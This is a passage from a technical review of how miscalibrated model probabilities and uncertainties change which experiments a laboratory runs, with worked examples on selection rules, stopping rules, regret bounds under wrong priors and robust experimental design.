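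Calibrating a score sometimes requires reordering the cases. For one confidence score in that work, answers were right about 75% of the time at a score of 0.2, 63% at 0.5 and 90% at 0.8. No increasing function can fix this, because the answers scored 0.5 belong below those scored 0.2. *Uncertainty in Language Models* (2024) proves that, for yes-or-no outcomes, a strictly order-preserving correction can calibrate a score only if the score already ranks cases correctly. If binning helps a laboratory find more hits from such a score, the benefit comes from better discrimination, even though binning is presented as a calibration method.

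When experiments differ in price, miscalibration can change which one is run even if the model ranks the probabilities correctly. Suppose one candidate has a 60% chance of success and costs 2, while another has a 40% chance and costs 1. The cheaper one offers more expected successes per unit of money, 0.40 against 0.30. An overconfident model that gives them 90% and 10% would favor the more expensive one, 0.45 against 0.10. Halving both probabilities would not change the choice, because it halves both ratios.

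### Comparing a probability with a price

In the earlier crystal problem, an attempt used resources worth half a hit, a perfect test used resources worth a tenth of a hit, and testing was worthwhile for probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8. Suppose a candidate's true probability is 0.4 but the model's estimate is 0.1. The test's expected benefit is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 hits, twice the value of the resources it uses. The laboratory calculates a benefit of only 0.05 hits from the model's estimate, so it skips the test, drops the candidate and loses 0.1 hits on average.

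Overstating the probability can be worse. If the model's probability is 0.9, the laboratory attempts the candidate untested, which is worth 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, when testing first would have been worth +0.1. A probability of 0.7 is as far from the true value of 0.4 as 0.1 is, but the laboratory still tests first, as it does for any probability between 0.2 and 0.8. The size of the error matters here only if it moves the model's probability past one of those two thresholds.

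A model that ranks two candidates correctly can also lead a laboratory to test the wrong one if its probabilities are miscalibrated. Suppose the true probabilities are 0.5 and 0.8, and the model halves them to 0.25 and 0.40. A perfect test is worth 0.25 for the first candidate and 0.10 for the second, but the model's probabilities put these values at 0.125 and 0.20. A laboratory that can run only one test would therefore choose the second candidate instead of the first. This happens because a test is worth most when the probability is 0.5, and halving the probabilities makes the second candidate the closer of the two to 0.5.

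A laboratory can make this kind of error without stating any probabilities. Screening programmes commonly keep a crystal if its predicted energy is at or below a fixed cut-off. An attempt is worth making when its probability of success is at least its cost, so the cut-off is the best choice only if a failed attempt costs a particular fraction of a hit. Kang and colleagues calculated that fraction for 25 models trained on data from the same database, and it ranged from 0.18 to 0.48. A laboratory that changes models but keeps the cut-off has therefore changed its assumption about costs, probably without noticing.

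### Merging rankings from different groups

A model may be calibrated for one family of materials and overconfident about another. Suppose a laboratory can afford two of these four experiments:

| Candidate | True probability | Stated probability |
|---|---|---|
| Oxide 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Oxide 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Sulfide 1 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Sulfide 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

The ranking within each family is right, but the merged list puts both sulfides first. Testing them gives 1.0 hits on average, while testing the best pair, Oxide 1 and Sulfide 1, gives 1.3.

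Platt scaling fitted to the whole list would not help, because it applies the same increasing function to every score and so would leave Sulfide 2 above Oxide 1. The laboratory needs a separate correction for each family. Calibration improves the choice of experiments here by correcting the ranking. The same problem comes up when two models each score part of the pool.

Kang and colleagues grouped crystals by their anion, the negatively charged component, and tried a separate correction for each group. In the worst group, the error in the predicted share of stable crystals fell from 1.7 to 0.5 percentage points. That makes probabilities from different groups more comparable, though an error of 1.7 points would reorder only candidates whose probabilities were already close.

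In the extreme case, each candidate's probability is distorted differently. In *Calibrated Uncertainty Sampling for Active Learning*, Bui, Maifeld-Carucci and Liu (2025) trained a classifier of handwritten digits by repeatedly labelling the images it was least confident about. They then multiplied the classifier's raw scores, or logits, by a different random factor for each image. With two classes, logits of 2 and 1 correspond to confidences of 88% and 73%, and multiplying the first by a quarter lowers its confidence to 62%, below the other. Bui and colleagues report that the distorted version was less accurate than their own method because it selected uninformative images. They attribute this to poor calibration, but the random factors also scramble the order of the images, so the experiment can't separate the effect of poor calibration from that of reordering.

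### Weighing a forecast against its uncertainty

Exploratory selection rules add a bonus for uncertainty, and miscalibration changes the size of that bonus. Suppose candidate A has a predicted result of 0.60 with an uncertainty of 0.05, and candidate B has a predicted result of 0.50 with an uncertainty of 0.20. If the score is the sum of the two, B is chosen because it scores 0.70 and A scores 0.65. If the model is overconfident and its uncertainties are half as large as they should be, A is chosen because it scores 0.625 and B scores 0.60.

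Suppose a search runs the experiment with the highest sum of prediction and uncertainty. B's prediction is 0.10 lower than A's, and its true uncertainty is 0.15 higher. The search therefore picks B only if the model's stated uncertainties are more than two-thirds of the true ones. If they were 20% too low, it would still pick B. *Online Calibrated and Conformal Prediction Improves Bayesian Optimization* (2021) shows a search that didn't explore the lowest point of a test function because the model's uncertainty ranges were too narrow.

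*CLEAR* (Azizi, Bodik and colleagues, 2025) argues that errors of this kind are usually secondary. It separates relative uncertainty (which predictions are less certain than others) from absolute uncertainty (whether the ranges have the right width). *NOMU* (2021), an earlier method for estimating uncertainty, had treated these as two almost independent problems. *CLEAR* argues that only the ranking of uncertainty matters in active learning, because the aim is to find the inputs the model is least sure about. In Bayesian optimization, it argues, many acquisition rules depend more on relative than on absolute uncertainty. In support, it notes that adding the same constant to every prediction does not change which candidate is selected.

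The claim about active learning is correct for pure uncertainty sampling, which always picks the candidate with the largest uncertainty, because a distortion that keeps the uncertainties in order doesn't change the choice. It also holds for information gain about each candidate's own result when predictions are normal and all experiments are equally noisy. The gain is then $\tfrac12\log_2(1+\sigma^2/\tau^2)$ bits, where $\tau$ is the standard deviation of the noise, and it rises with the uncertainty $\sigma$. But keeping the probabilities in order doesn't always keep the uncertainties in order. In the earlier pair with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.8, halving both kept the probabilities in order but made the wrong candidate look more uncertain.

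The argument about Bayesian optimization is weaker. An uncertainty bonus that is the same everywhere has no effect on the choice, because adding 0.1 to the scores of both A and B leaves the gap between them unchanged. But the width of the ranges can matter when they differ, and overconfidence often shrinks ranges in proportion. If the uncertainties of A and B are both halved, B is still four times as uncertain as A, yet the choice changes. This is because the choice depends on how the difference in uncertainty compares with the difference between the predictions, and only the difference in uncertainty has halved.

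Both works that Azizi and colleagues cite for this claim contain evidence that the scale of the uncertainties matters. *Greed is Good* (De Ath, Everson and colleagues, 2019) explains that an upper confidence bound with zero weight on uncertainty always picks the best prediction and may settle too early on a local peak, while one with a very large weight only explores and may improve very slowly. Multiplying every uncertainty by a constant has the same effect as multiplying that weight by the same constant. A laboratory could therefore compensate for overconfidence by raising the weight, if it knew how overconfident the model was.

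*Bayesian Optimization-based Combinatorial Assignment* (2022), the other work, uses upper bounds to decide which bundles of goods to ask bidders about in an auction. The highest bound consistent with the bids so far jumps when a single item joins a known bundle, and then often stays flat. A search using that bound would keep adding one item to bundles it had already asked about. The remedy was a lower bound that the designers could adjust. (The two bounds also differ in shape, so this is not a clean test of scale.)

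Azizi and colleagues are entirely right about one common rule, probability of improvement. It depends only on $z$, which has the uncertainty as its divisor, so halving every uncertainty doubles every $z$ and preserves the order. Under expected improvement, the same change can alter the order. Li and Luo (2026), in *Robust Bayesian Optimization via Tempered Posteriors*, write both rules as one formula, $\sigma^g$ times a function of $z$. The formula gives probability of improvement when $g = 0$, which removes the separate factor of $\sigma$, and expected improvement when $g = 1$, which keeps it.

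Overconfidence can change which experiment is run under one selection rule but not another. The three candidates in the earlier table have predicted yields of 71 ± 1, 72 ± 5 and 66 ± 10, against a record of 70. If the model was overconfident and the true uncertainties are twice as large, probability of improvement still selects the candidate at 71, but expected improvement switches from the candidate at 72 to the one at 66. Their expected improvement scores change from 3.2 and 2.3 to 5.1 and 6.1, respectively.

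(Changing the scale of everything at once is harmless. As *DT-PBO* (2025) shows for a rule that compares pairs of candidates, rescaling the predictions and the uncertainties together multiplies every score by the same constant. Reporting yields as fractions instead of percentages is an example.)

Miscalibration can change which experiment is chosen without making the choice worse. De Ath and colleagues prove that expected improvement and the upper confidence bound never pick a candidate if another has both a higher prediction and a higher uncertainty. This still holds if the model misstates every uncertainty by the same factor, so such an error can only replace one defensible trade-off with another. In their tests on ten benchmark problems, usually picking the best prediction and occasionally choosing at random was generally at least as effective as the standard rules, particularly on small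 budgets. *Transfer Learning Architectures for Scalable Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization* (2026) found that the benefit of exploring varied between benchmarks. In one comparison, even the most robust exploring rule had roughly twice the regret of always picking the best prediction. On problems that described molecules by numerical features, the best-calibrated surrogates were the weakest optimizers. An overconfident model may accidentally help if the rule explores more than the problem requires.

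### Deciding when to stop

Deciding whether to stop requires comparing the value of one more experiment with its cost, so the scale of the uncertainty matters even when the ranking of candidates is perfect. *Cost-aware Stopping for Bayesian Optimization* (Xie, Cai and colleagues, 2025) proposes stopping the search when no remaining candidate has an expected improvement greater than its cost.

Suppose the best yield so far is 70%, a trial costs as much as one percentage point of yield is worth, and a well-calibrated model predicts a yield of 68 ± 5% for the best remaining candidate. The expected improvement is 1.15 points, so the trial is worth running. If the model is overconfident and predicts 68 ± 2.5%, the expected improvement falls to 0.30 points, and the search ends too early, losing the chance of a better result. If 2.5 is the correct uncertainty and an underconfident model gives 5,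 the laboratory spends the value of a full point on a trial worth only 0.30 points.

Wilson (2024), in *Stopping Bayesian Optimization with Probabilistic Regret Bounds*, measured the effect using a different rule, which stops once the model gives at least a 95% probability that the best point found is close enough to the optimum. In one test he drew functions at random from a known model with four inputs and almost no noise. When the search used that true model, it stopped after a median of 64 trials and succeeded in 99% of runs. When it had to estimate the model's settings from the data, those figures fell to 61 trials and 88%. The success rate of an older rule, based on the gap between confidence bounds, fell from 97% to 66%.

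These drops partly reflect poorer choices during the search, since the fitted model also picked the trials. But Wilson also calculated the smallest fixed budget that would have succeeded in 95% of runs, and it rose from 64 trials to 79 with the fitted model. That search needed more trials, but the rule stopped it after slightly fewer. Wilson recommends starting with cautious assumptions about the function, so that the model is less likely to become overconfident, and setting a large fixed budget in case the model never becomes confident enough to stop.

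The number of trials can be very sensitive to how the uncertainty is scaled. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) describes software that estimates how often a language model succeeds at a task. The software can stop testing when the width of its uncertainty range, multiplied by a caution factor, falls below a target. For a model that succeeded 0.65% of the time, a factor of 1 allowed it to stop after 120 trials with an estimate of 2.7%, about four times too high. A factor of 5 delayed stopping until 910 trials, when the estimate was 0.8%. Factors of 10 or more used most of the budget for little extra accuracy.

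*When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* (2026) reports that language models that look up documents to answer science questions sometimes stopped before they had found all the documents they needed, and sometimes continued after they had enough. Older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet tended to continue too long. The study calls the runs that stopped early overconfident and those that continued too long underconfident. But it labels them by when they stopped rather than by any stated probability, so it doesn't show that miscalibrated probabilities caused these errors.

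### Overreacting to a result

Probabilities that are right before an experiment can be wrong after it. Suppose a laboratory has two compounds left to test, R with a 75% chance of working and S with a 50% chance. A close relative of R has just failed, and such a failure is twice as likely if R doesn't work as if it does. The odds on R fall from 3:1 to 3:2, a 60% chance, so R is still the better choice.

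Suppose the laboratory took two readings of the failed compound from the same culture, and the model treats them as independent. It halves the odds twice instead of once, to 3:4 (43%), so the laboratory tests S. The expected number of hits from the next experiment falls from 0.6 to 0.5. A calibration check before the readings would have found nothing wrong with the model.

One remedy is a *tempered* update, which gives each result less weight by raising the likelihood of the data to a power $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the fourfold change in the odds becomes twofold, which exactly cancels the double counting. For the surrogate models commonly used in Bayesian optimization, Li and Luo show that tempering is equivalent to assuming noisier measurements, with a variance of $\sigma^2/\alpha$ instead of $\sigma^2$.

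A search of a curve with several peaks, using probability of improvement, illustrates the problem. The tallest peaks reach 0.929. After ten steps, the ordinary search had a best reading of 0.817 and was still sampling around a lower peak. Tempering multiplies the weight of each result by $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the search found one of the tallest peaks and had a best reading of 0.968, which is above the true maximum because of noise. Halving the weight, with $\alpha = 0.5$, was not enough, and the best reading was only 0.819. Multiplying all the uncertainties by a constant would not have changed this rule's choices. Tempering changed them because it alters the predictions as well as the uncertainties, by different amounts at different points.

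That was a single run on a curve chosen to show the effect. Li and Luo also tested 61 benchmark problems with a version that sets $\alpha$ from the model's errors so far. With expected improvement and Gaussian noise, tempering gave lower final regret on 39 problems and higher regret on 17. Results were mixed when the noise occasionally produced extreme readings. Their theory shows that a very small $\alpha$ isn't always better, because the model can then learn too little from each result.

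### Which errors can alter which choices

| Choice rule | Errors that leave the choice unchanged | Errors that can alter it |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability, equal prices | Any order-preserving distortion | Different distortions in different groups |
| Highest probability per unit of price | Multiplying all probabilities by a constant | Other distortions, even order-preserving ones |
| Attempt, test or drop | Errors that stay between the same thresholds | Errors that cross a threshold |
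| Largest uncertainty | Any order-preserving distortion of the uncertainties | Anything that reorders the uncertainties, such as halving all success probabilities |
| Probability of improvement | Multiplying all uncertainties by a constant | Adding a constant to all uncertainties; errors that differ between candidates |
| Upper confidence bound | Adding a constant to all predictions or all uncertainties | Multiplying all uncertainties by a constant |
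| Expected improvement | Rescaling predictions, uncertainties and the best result together | Multiplying all uncertainties by a constant |
| Stop when no experiment is worth its price | Errors too small to move the best remaining value across the price | Overconfidence (stops early) or underconfidence (stops late) |
| Any rule, after a new result | Overreaction that leaves the updated scores in the same order | Overreaction or underreaction that reorders them, even if all earlier probabilities were right |

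## How many extra experiments can wrong probabilities cost in theory?

An error in a model's probabilities that changes which experiment a laboratory runs may waste almost none of its experiments or most of them. In a few idealised problems, we can calculate the number of extra experiments exactly. For more realistic searches, theorists have proved upper limits on that number, but many of these limits are too loose to help a laboratory that can run only 20 or 50 experiments.

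### Identifying one true hypothesis

Suppose exactly one of several hypotheses is true, and the laboratory can test any group of them to learn, without error, whether the true one is in it. A plan is then a tree of yes-or-no questions. No plan can average fewer tests than the entropy $H(p)$, because a yes-or-no answer removes at most one bit of uncertainty on average.

To reach that minimum, a plan would spend $\log_2(1/p(x))$ tests on each hypothesis *x*, so that likely hypotheses take few tests and unlikely ones take many. A laboratory with beliefs *q* aims for $\log_2(1/q(x))$ tests instead. If the true probabilities are *p*, its average is

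$$\sum_x p(x)\log_2\frac{1}{q(x)} = H(p) + D(p\,\|\,q), \qquad D(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_x p(x)\log_2\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

The extra term *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the beliefs are right, positive otherwise, and infinite if the laboratory has given the true hypothesis a probability of zero. The left-hand side is also the expected logarithmic score of the beliefs, in bits, so improving that score by one bit saves about one test.

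The figure of one test is approximate because tests come in whole numbers. The wrong-code theorem in Cover and Thomas's textbook *Elements of Information Theory* accounts for this, and it applies here because a tree of yes-or-no questions is also a binary code. If the plan rounds each $\log_2(1/q(x))$ up to a whole number, the average number of tests lies between $H(p)+D(p\,\|\,q)$ and $H(p)+D(p\,\|\,q)+1$.

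With four hypotheses whose true probabilities are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, the best plan is to test the first, then the second, then the third. The table shows the average number of tests if the laboratory uses the plan that would be best under various beliefs about these probabilities.

| Beliefs behind the plan | Divergence (bits) | Average tests | Extra tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct: 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/8 | 0 | 1.75 | 0 |
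| Equal: 1/4 each | 0.25 | 2 | 0.25 |
| Wrong order: 1/8, 1/8, 1/4, 1/2 | 0.875 | 2.625 | 0.875 |
| Overconfident: 73%, 18%, 4.5%, 4.5% | 0.21 | 1.75 | 0 |
| Underconfident: 33%, 26%, 21%, 21% | 0.11 | 2 | 0.25 |

In the first three rows, the number of extra tests equals the divergence. The overconfident beliefs come from squaring the correct probabilities and rescaling them to add up to 1. They have a divergence of 0.21 bits but require no extra tests, because they lead to the same plan as the correct probabilities. The underconfident beliefs come from taking cube roots instead of squaring. Their divergence is smaller, but they add a quarter of a test, because the probabilities are close enough to equal that the best plan starts by splitting the hypotheses into two pairs. The divergence is therefore an idealised figure, and for a single small problem it can overestimate or underestimate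 the number of extra tests.

### Miscalibrated beliefs and uninformative ones

The figure becomes accurate when a laboratory identifies many unknowns together, because rounding then adds at most one test to the whole group. It can therefore be used to calculate how many extra tests the errors of the four forecasters from the first section would cause. Suppose a laboratory wants to know the outcome of every one of 100 independent experiments, half with an 80% chance of success and half with a 20% chance, and it may ask any yes-or-no question about the whole set.

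| Forecaster | Tests needed with its stated probabilities | Tests needed after perfect recalibration |
|---|---|---|
| Constant (always 50%) | 100 | 100 |
| Lowball (20% for every success, 10% for every failure) | 124 | 0 |
| Measured (80% or 20%, correctly) | 72 | 72 |
| Bold (95% or 5% instead) | 92 | 72 |

Constant and Bold both require more tests than Measured. Constant's probabilities are calibrated but carry 0.278 bits less information per experiment than Measured's, and recalibration can't supply the difference. Bold's probabilities carry the same information as Measured's but are miscalibrated, which loses 0.202 bits per experiment. Recalibration recovers all of that loss. Lowball's probabilities already identify every outcome, but a plan that takes them literally would do worse than testing the experiments one at a time.

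Few laboratories can ask arbitrary questions about 100 experiments at once. The nearest common equivalent is pooling several samples in one assay. A laboratory that must learn every outcome by running the experiments one at a time will run all 100, whichever forecaster it uses. But when tests are noisy, making up for lost information takes more of them. A test that is right 80% of the time provides at most 0.278 bits, so one lost bit takes roughly 3.6 such tests to replace.

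### Searching for a first success

Many laboratories need only one working candidate and can stop testing once they find it. Suppose candidate A has a 50% chance of working and costs 1 to test, candidate B has a 30% chance and costs 0.5, and the two results are independent. Testing A first costs 1, plus 0.5 for B in the 50% of cases where A fails, for an average of 1.25. Testing B first costs 0.5, plus 1 for A in the 70% of cases where B fails, for an average of 1.2.

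B should go first because it offers more probability per unit of cost, 0.6 against 0.5. In general, testing A first costs $c_A + (1-p_A)c_B$ and testing B first costs $c_B + (1-p_B)c_A$. The second is lower exactly when $p_B/c_B > p_A/c_A$. The same comparison applies to any two neighbours in a longer list, so the best order for the whole list runs from the highest ratio to the lowest. (This holds only if results are independent.)

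The loss from putting A first is $p_B c_A - p_A c_B$, or 0.05, about 4% of the cost. A laboratory makes this mistake if it has A's chance right but puts B's below 25%, and the loss is the same whether it puts B's chance at 24% or 1%. Candidates that are easy to swap have nearly equal ratios, so the most likely swaps add the least to the cost. In the previous section, an overconfident model preferred a candidate with a 60% chance and a cost of 2 to one with a 40% chance and a cost of 1. In a search for one success, that mistake raises the average cost from 2.2 to 2.4, or 9%.

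Losses can be much larger when the whole ranking is wrong. Suppose there are ten equally priced candidates, five with an 80% chance of success and five with a 20% chance. Finding a success takes 1.25 tests on average in the best order, 1.93 in random order, which is the best Constant can do, and 3.77 in the reverse of the best order. Recalibrating Bold would save no tests here, since its order is already right.

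### Regret when the starting beliefs are wrong

In the problems so far, the laboratory fixed its beliefs at the start. In most searches, it revises them after each result, and the data may correct initial beliefs that were wrong. Theorists usually study this with a set of options that the laboratory can try repeatedly, such as several versions of a procedure. They measure the *total regret*, which is how much worse the trials did altogether than if every one had used the best option.

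Even a correct prior (the beliefs held before any data) leaves some regret, because the laboratory needs trials to find out which option is best. Bubeck and Liu (2013), in *Prior-free and prior-dependent regret bounds for Thompson Sampling*, proved that with a correct prior, however vague, Thompson sampling's average total regret over *n* trials of *K* options is at most $14\sqrt{nK}$, for results scored from 0 to 1. Regret per trial therefore shrinks towards zero. But with ten options, the limit falls below *n*, the largest possible regret, only after 1,960 trials. A later bound replaces the constant with the square root of the entropy of the belief about which option is best, so the limit is lower when correct beliefs are more informative, and zero if the laboratory already knows the answer.

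*On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling* (Liu and Li, 2015) analyses the effect of a wrong prior in the simplest case, with two options and two possible models of how they behave. If the prior gives the true model a small probability *p*, total regret over *T* trials can grow in proportion to $\sqrt{T/p}$. It can grow no faster than this, provided that no single result can shift the odds between the models too far. Reducing *p* from 50% to 1% therefore multiplies the worst-case regret by about seven. If the prior strongly favours the true model, the worst-case regret is instead proportional to $\sqrt{(1-p)T}$.

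Their worst case shows why recovery is slow. Option 2 works half the time under both models. Option 1 works slightly more than half the time under the true model and slightly less under the false one, so only option 1 can distinguish them. Thompson sampling picks each option with the current probability that it is the best, so a laboratory that gives the true model a 1% probability will at first run option 1 in only one trial in a hundred, on average. A greedy rule, which always runs the option with the higher predicted success rate, would never run option 1, so the laboratory would never learn which model is true.

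Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, allow any two priors and any number of options. Let $\varepsilon$ be the total-variation distance between the true prior and the one in use, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. Over *H* trials, if the options' average results differ by at most *B*, the wrong prior changes Thompson sampling's expected total result by at most

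$$2H^2\,\varepsilon\,B$$

The number of trials, *H*, is squared because it enters the proof twice. At each trial, the wrong prior leads to a different choice with probability at most $2\varepsilon$, so the chance that this happens at some point in the search is at most $2H\varepsilon$. After the two searches first differ, each of up to *H* trials can lose *B*. With 20 trials that each succeed or fail, and priors that never differ by more than half a percentage point, the limit is a loss of 4 successes out of 20. Simchowitz and colleagues also construct priors for which the loss is about a quarter of the limit, in problems with far more options than trials, so no general proof could lower the limit by more than a factor of about four.

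Larger errors soon make the limit useless. When Bold gives 95% instead of 80%, the distance is 0.15 for a single experiment, and from the fourth trial onwards the limit is more than the laboratory could lose. The guarantee also requires that a small change in beliefs cause only a small change in the chances of choosing each option. Thompson sampling meets this condition because it chooses at random. A rule that always takes the highest score may not, since a tiny change in beliefs can change which option it picks.

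According to Simchowitz and colleagues, a very long search needs only a "grain of truth", meaning a prior that gives the real situation some small probability. A short search doesn't have time to recover from a wrong prior. In their simulations of ten-trial searches with six options, learning the options' average results from past searches helped, and also learning how those results were correlated helped considerably more.

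### Errors that return after every result

A bad prior introduces error once, and data can gradually reduce it, but a faulty method for updating beliefs introduces error again after every result. Faulty updates are common because computing the exact updated belief is often too slow, so programs approximate it.

Phan, Abbasi-Yadkori and Domke (2019), in *Thompson Sampling with Approximate Inference*, give an example with two options whose average results are 0.6 and 0.5. The prior wrongly puts these averages at 0.1 and 0.9, which favours the worse option. Over 100 trials, exact Thompson sampling usually worked out which option was better. An overconfident version, which sampled at every step from a belief with 0.3 times the correct standard deviation, mostly kept running the worse option, and by the end its data still hadn't settled which was better. A third version, with 4.5 times the correct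 standard deviation, learned the right order but kept wasting trials on the worse option. Both had more regret than the exact version.

Phan and colleagues prove that such errors can make total regret grow in proportion to the number of trials, so that the loss per trial never shrinks, even if the error at each step stays below a small constant. In one case, the better option is never tried because the approximation ignores it and results from the worse option provide no information about which is better. Occasional trials of randomly chosen options can fix this, and their share can fall towards zero as long as they never stop altogether. But they don't help unless the approximation has to become confident when the exact belief does, since otherwise it can keep putting weight on the worse option whatever the evidence.

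A similar result covers searches that use an upper confidence bound. Yu, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Large Language Models to Compile Task-Relevant Context into Bayesian Optimisation*, study searches in which a language model writes the surrogate model from background documents, and prove a limit on regret when that surrogate is wrong. Leaving out two small terms, the average regret per trial is at most

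$$2\sqrt{\frac{C\,\beta_T\,\gamma_T}{T}} \;+\; \Delta_{\max}\sqrt{\frac{\bar\kappa_T}{2}}$$

The first term is the regret from exploration, which occurs even when the search uses correct beliefs. In this term, $\gamma_T$ is the most information that *T* trials could provide, $\beta_T$ sets the width of the confidence bounds, and *C* depends on the noise. The term shrinks with more trials if $\beta_T\gamma_T$ grows more slowly than *T*. In the second term, $\Delta_{\max}$ is the largest possible regret in one trial, and $\bar\kappa_T$ is the average divergence between the correct belief and the surrogate's, in natural-logarithm units. The proof assumes a finite set of candidates and a Gaussian process surrogate, whose predictions for all candidates are jointly normal.

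An average divergence of 0.02 adds at most a tenth of $\Delta_{\max}$ per trial. But the divergence covers the beliefs about all candidates jointly, so it grows with the number of candidates. If the surrogate's standard deviations are half the correct ones, each independent candidate adds 0.81 to the divergence. With three candidates, the second term already exceeds $\Delta_{\max}$, so the limit rules nothing out. It therefore can't show whether halving the uncertainties of a realistic surrogate would reduce a search's efficiency by 1% or 50%.

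Yu, Roy and colleagues call a belief calibrated only if it equals the correct belief given everything in the documents, which is stricter than requiring probabilities to match frequencies. They split the divergence exactly into information the surrogate failed to keep and error in the probabilities it gives based on the information it kept. Constant's loss of 0.278 bits would come entirely from missing information, and Bold's loss of 0.202 bits entirely from error in its probabilities.

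Data can remove the second term of the limit under three conditions: the surrogate can represent the real function and noise, its prior doesn't rule them out, and the search collects results that move the surrogate's beliefs closer to the correct ones. If the surrogate is wrong only in the first five of 50 trials, the error adds at most a tenth of $\Delta_{\max}$ to the average, however large the error was. The third condition is the hardest to guarantee, because an overconfident surrogate may steer the search away from the candidates whose results would correct it. If the surrogate can't represent the real function, the worst-case limit includes a loss per trial that more data never removes.

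### When every candidate model is wrong

Barlas, Sloman and Kaski (2025) point out in *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* that choosing experiments by information gain relies on the model twice, once to pick the experiment and again to interpret the result. If none of the candidate models is true, this method may pick experiments whose data make the model look right.

Suppose the true result at a setting *x* between 0 and 1 is $x^2$, plus a little noise, and the laboratory fits a straight line. The line's position is always least certain at one end of the range or the other, so choosing by information gain puts every experiment at $x = 0$ or $x = 1$. The results there average 0 and 1, so the fitted line settles on $y = x$. Every new result agrees with the model, and its stated uncertainty keeps shrinking, but at $x = 0.5$ it predicts 0.5 when the truth is 0.25.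 Its mean squared error over the whole range is 1/30. Choosing settings at random would lead to the line $y = x - 1/6$, with an error of 1/180, six times smaller.

Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias*, found the same pattern in simulations. They ran 1,000 simulated studies of 100 experiments each, in which the true relationship was a quadratic curve. When the model was also quadratic, choosing experiments by information gain reduced prediction error faster than choosing them at random. When the model was a straight line, choosing by information gain ended with a larger error than random choice, and the problem was worse when the true curve was further from any straight line. With this kind of model, even a very surprising result doesn't change which experiments are chosen next.

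They repeated the test with simulated people choosing between gambles. The model assumed that people maximise expected utility, the textbook theory of rational choice. When the simulated people did maximise expected utility, choosing questions by information gain revealed their preferences faster than asking random questions. When they instead followed prospect theory, which describes real choices better, choosing questions by information gain led to systematically worse predictions of their answers than asking random ones.

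Assuming more noise than there was reduced the harm. In the curve-fitting test, a tenfold increase in the assumed noise removed nearly all of it. To find out why, Sloman and colleagues kept the experiments that the original model had chosen and changed only the noise used to interpret them. The benefit was almost the same, so the wider uncertainty had made the predictions less overconfident but had hardly improved the choice of experiments. Sloman and colleagues add that assuming too much noise weakens the conclusions a laboratory can draw from a given amount of data.

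Later work tries to improve the choice itself. Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, split the prediction error of a wrong model into three parts. With $f^*$ for the truth, $\bar f$ for the best version of the model and $\hat f$ for the version fitted to the data, the average error is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\bar f - f^*)^2\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f - \bar f)^2\big] + 2\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\bar f - f^*)(\hat f - \bar f)\big]$$

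No amount of data can reduce the first part, which is 1/180 in the straight-line example. The second part is the error from fitting the wrong line, which is 1/36 in that example. The third is zero there, but for other models it can be positive or negative, depending on whether the first two errors reinforce or offset each other. Their selection rule multiplies information gain by two factors. One is larger for settings like those where the laboratory will use the model, and the other is larger for settings where the errors are likely to offset each other.

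The rule had the lowest prediction error in all three of Tang and colleagues' simulated problems with a wrong model, ahead of both plain information gain and random choice. In one problem, locating sources of sound, the error under plain information gain rose slightly as experiments accumulated. In two of the three problems, the rule chose the least representative experiments of any method, so spreading experiments evenly can't be the whole remedy. Someone must also tune the rule's settings, and Tang and colleagues leave open how to automate this.

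Other methods change how much weight each result gets. Barlas and colleagues simulated a search for two hidden signal sources in which some readings were corrupt. Standard information gain did not locate both sources. A version that gave less weight to readings far from their predicted values, both when planning and when updating, located both.

Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues (2026), in *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design*, treat the problem as a game against an opponent who may distort the model, within limits, to make the experiment as uninformative as possible. The best response is to update with the tempered rule described earlier, which raises the likelihood to a power $\alpha$ below 1. The score for an experiment becomes

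$$I_\alpha = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha-1}\,\log_2\sum_y\Big(\sum_\theta p(\theta)\,p(y\mid\theta)^\alpha\Big)^{1/\alpha}$$

This score approaches the ordinary information gain as $\alpha$ approaches 1, and zero for every experiment as $\alpha$ approaches 0. Using it can change which experiment is chosen. For a hypothesis at 50%, a test that is right 80% of the time has an ordinary gain of 0.278 bits. A second test gives a reading only a quarter of the time, but that reading is always right, and its gain is 0.25 bits. With $\alpha = 0.5$ the scores become 0.152 and 0.193, so the cautious rule selects the second test. The laboratory has to choose $\alpha$ before it has any data on how wrong its model is.

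A laboratory can also look for a better model. Murphy's system for finding reaction equations tests its best current equation against an experimental result it hasn't yet used. If the error is too large, it prompts a language model to propose new equations. The check can work only if the new experiment is somewhere the current model fails. In the straight-line example, results from either end of the range would always pass, but a single trial near the middle would reveal the curve. Choosing by information gain never leads to that trial, so the laboratory has to choose some of its experiments another way.

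## Does recalibration speed up Bayesian optimization in controlled tests?

Researchers can measure how recalibration affects a search by running the search twice, once with the surrogate model's own uncertainty and once with a corrected version. They usually search a mathematical function whose lowest point they already know, so they can calculate regret. They also use hyperparameter tuning, which means choosing a machine-learning model's settings, such as its learning rate, and makes each trial a full training run. In most of these tests, lower results are better.

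Small tests from 2021 onwards found that recalibration sped up the search, but much larger tests in 2023 found that it generally didn't. Two later studies suggest that the effect depends on the acquisition rule and on which part of the prediction the correction targets.

### Recalibrating after every trial

Recalibration normally needs a separate set of labelled cases, but a search has only a few results and the surrogate needs all of them. Deshpande and Kuleshov, in work first released in 2021 and revised in 2023, reuse the search's own results. After every trial, their program does the following:

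1. For each of the *N* results so far, it refits the surrogate to the other *N* − 1 and records the quantile of the prediction at which the omitted result falls.
2. It counts the share of omitted results at or below each stated quantile, which gives a correction curve *R*. If four of ten omitted results fall below the surrogate's 10% quantile, for example, *R* turns 10% into 40%.
3. It refits the surrogate to all *N* results, corrects the predictions with *R*, and picks the next trial with the usual acquisition rule.

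This requires no extra trials, only extra computing. In their software, the correction widens or narrows the standard deviation of each prediction.

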